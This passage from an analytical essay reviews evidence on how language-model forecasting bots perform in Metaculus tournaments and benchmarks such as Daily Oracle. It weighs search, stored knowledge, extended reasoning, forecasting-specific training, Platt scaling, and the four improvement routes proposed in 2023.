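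The choice of search service matters much less. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 11 bots that all used DeepSeek R1 but searched in different ways, and its *FutureEval Spring Results* found no differences beyond noise. Using several sources does seem to help. In an autumn 2025 survey of 39 bot makers, the number of sources correlated at 0.42 with the total score. Makers who connect more sources may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain part of the correlation.

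It is harder to measure what a model's stored knowledge adds once it has the news. One approach is to see how the model performs as that knowledge ages. In Wilson and Bash's account of the Metaculus tournaments, a bot based on GPT-4o came 4th in the third quarter of 2024, 17th in the fourth, and 44th, second to last, in the first quarter of 2025. It could still read current news. But its rivals were also adopting better models, so its fall in the rankings doesn't show that its forecasts got worse.

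The Daily Oracle benchmark tests the same models on questions spanning four years. As the models' training text became older, accuracy fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and by 11.3% on multiple-choice questions. Giving the models relevant articles reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it, which suggests that recent background knowledge helps a model even when it has the news. However, the benchmark is a backtest, and it includes the question about the trash can in Detroit. If some of the early events were in a model's training text, part of the decline would occur because the model could no longer rely on memorised answers.

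In Lu's results, GPT-4o forecast better than the smaller GPT-4o mini, scoring 0.188 to 0.274 (lower is better), although both have the same stated cutoff and received the same news. OpenAI hasn't published their sizes or explained how their training differed. Qwen3's developers did publish sizes. Its 235-billion-parameter version scored 0.192 and its 32-billion-parameter version 0.207, even though the larger one is a mixture-of-experts model with only 22 billion active parameters, fewer than the smaller one has.

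That fits the evidence that factual recall depends on a model's total size. But the difference of 0.015 is only slightly larger than the standard error of either score, and a larger model may also interpret the news better. Stored knowledge probably contributes to forecasts by supplying base rates and helping the model understand the news, but none of these comparisons shows how much it contributes.

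### Longer reasoning and training for forecasting

If forecasting depends mainly on weighing evidence, models that reason for longer should forecast better from the same news. Two tests allow this comparison. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran some models at both their ordinary and high reasoning settings. Lu's experiment included two pairs of models with the same stated cutoff: GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3, and DeepSeek V3 and the reasoning model R1.

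| Models compared | Measure | Without extended reasoning, or with less | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Metaculus score (higher is better) | 6.47 | 8.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Metaculus score (higher is better) | 6.20 | 8.94 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | Brier score (lower is better) | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Brier score (lower is better) | 0.180 | 0.195 |

Three of the four comparisons favour more reasoning, but the gains are modest, and the confidence intervals overlap in both Metaculus comparisons. DeepSeek R1 did slightly worse than V3, and the more expensive o3-pro, at 0.139, did no better than o3. Written steps help much more in mathematics, probably because a mathematics problem contains everything a model needs to solve it. A forecast can depend on information, such as an inspection report, that the model hasn't found and can't work out by reasoning.

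A model can also improve through training on past questions that rewards it for accurate forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a 32-billion-parameter model, Foresight-32B, that scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions after such training, while Qwen3-235B scored 0.211 without it (lower is better). The start-up Mantic used reinforcement learning to raise the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 38.6 to 45.8 on a Metaculus scale where higher is better. That brought it level with Gemini 3 Pro, a leading commercial model.

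This practice adds some knowledge, but probably not enough to explain these gains. More likely, the models learned to make better use of what they already knew. Both results come from backtests, though, and Paleka and colleagues point out a risk specific to this training. Training on later events can leak information about earlier ones. For example, a model that has learned who won an election can more easily "predict" who won the primaries.

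Forecasters can even improve results without changing the model or its information. Platt scaling adjusts a model's probabilities according to how its past forecasts turned out:

log(odds after) = a × log(odds before) + b

If a model tends to be overconfident, a will be less than 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a forecast of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes 67%, or odds of 2 to 1. In Metaculus's analysis, Platt scaling improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average. As of October 2025, the best models on ForecastBench were improving by about that much each year, although the two figures come from different questions. A noticeable part of the error in forecasts therefore arises at the last step, when the model turns its reasoning into a number.

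### The four routes proposed in 2023

The reply to the 2023 complaint listed four ways models might overcome their weakness: better prompting, scale and architecture, longer context, and outside tools. There is now some evidence on each.

**Prompting** has helped least. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, prompting alone can't make a weaker model match the best ones. Metaculus also searched for a better GPT-4.1 prompt by automatically testing many versions against the human crowd's forecasts. The winning prompt beat the original in development but did worse in the live tournament, scoring 2.76 points per question against the original's 4.71. When Lu told models to write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome, o3's Brier score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199.

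Prompts that ask for specific steps, such as calculating base rates, are more promising. Among the prize-winning bots of autumn 2025, 40% of the top 15 explicitly calculated base rates, compared with 7% of the bottom half, though this is only a correlation among a few dozen bots. Still, the writer in 2023 was right to doubt that prompting alone would make models as good as human forecasters.

The effects of **scale and architecture** are harder to judge because both change along with everything else about a model. In the first four Metaculus tournaments, good and bad bots differed most in their choice of model, and simple bots with the newest models often finished near the top. The best models' scores rise by about 0.9 points per question each month on Metaculus's scale. But this trend is based on release dates, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain comes from size and how much from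 training.

Newer models aren't always better forecasters. In spring 2026, GPT-5.1 scored 11.32 at its high reasoning setting and the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.62, though their confidence intervals overlap. Foresight-32B's success suggests that training method can matter more than size, at least in a backtest. Overall, there is good evidence that newer generations of models forecast better, but only weak evidence that scale or architecture is the reason.

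**Longer context** has become available, but no experiment here isolates its effect. Lu's 30 summaries were only two or three sentences each, perhaps 2,000 words in total, and would have fitted in the original GPT-4's context window. Given these summaries, o3 did better than GPT-4o by 0.053. A larger window lets a bot read more sources, and broader research is associated with better results. But nobody has shown that pasting in whole books, as the writer suggested, improves forecasts.

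The evidence is strongest for **outside tools**. Today's bots work roughly as the writer in 2023 proposed. In autumn 2025, the five best bots beat a simple GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question. The underlying models improve by 0.9 points a month, so that lead equals six to twelve months of their progress. Most winning bots also averaged or otherwise combined several forecasts for each question.

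Systems that search repeatedly, using what they have found to decide what to look for next, do better than those that search once. The least supported part of the proposal is that the program should reach its forecast by repeatedly updating a starting estimate. In two rounds of tests by Metaculus, prompts with "Bayesian" in their title, which emphasised this kind of updating, did significantly worse than other prompts. But the samples were small, and a model may update well without being told to.

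### Facts that the question doesn't mention

These results provide little evidence about the original complaint, because a search may supply the facts that a bot fails to recall. A bot can now be as accurate as a Pro even if it recalls no more relevant facts unprompted than GPT-4 did.

A bot that can search still needs unprompted recall, because it has to think of what to search for. For one question in the Metaculus Cup, Preseen's system read election results that Ethiopia's electoral board had published as PDFs in Amharic. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. A person or the system first had to realise that those documents might matter. In the bridge question, a model that never considers the bridge's age probably won't look up when it opened.

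Common forecasting methods also provide cues. Metaculus's standard prompt instructs a model to describe what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. Each instruction may lead the model to include a fact it would otherwise have left out. In autumn 2025, prize-winning bots called a model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the others, which gives a relevant fact more chances to appear.

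*Tetlock Among the Machines* comes closest to giving direct evidence. It notes that AI forecasters "sometimes miss connections other forecasters would make" and that human forecasters do too, but it gives no figures for either.

In a proper test, the tester would find relevant facts that the model knew but left out of its forecast, add them to the prompt, and ask for a new forecast. The improvement in Brier score would show how much accuracy the model had lost by failing to use those facts. None of the tournaments or benchmarks described here includes such a test.
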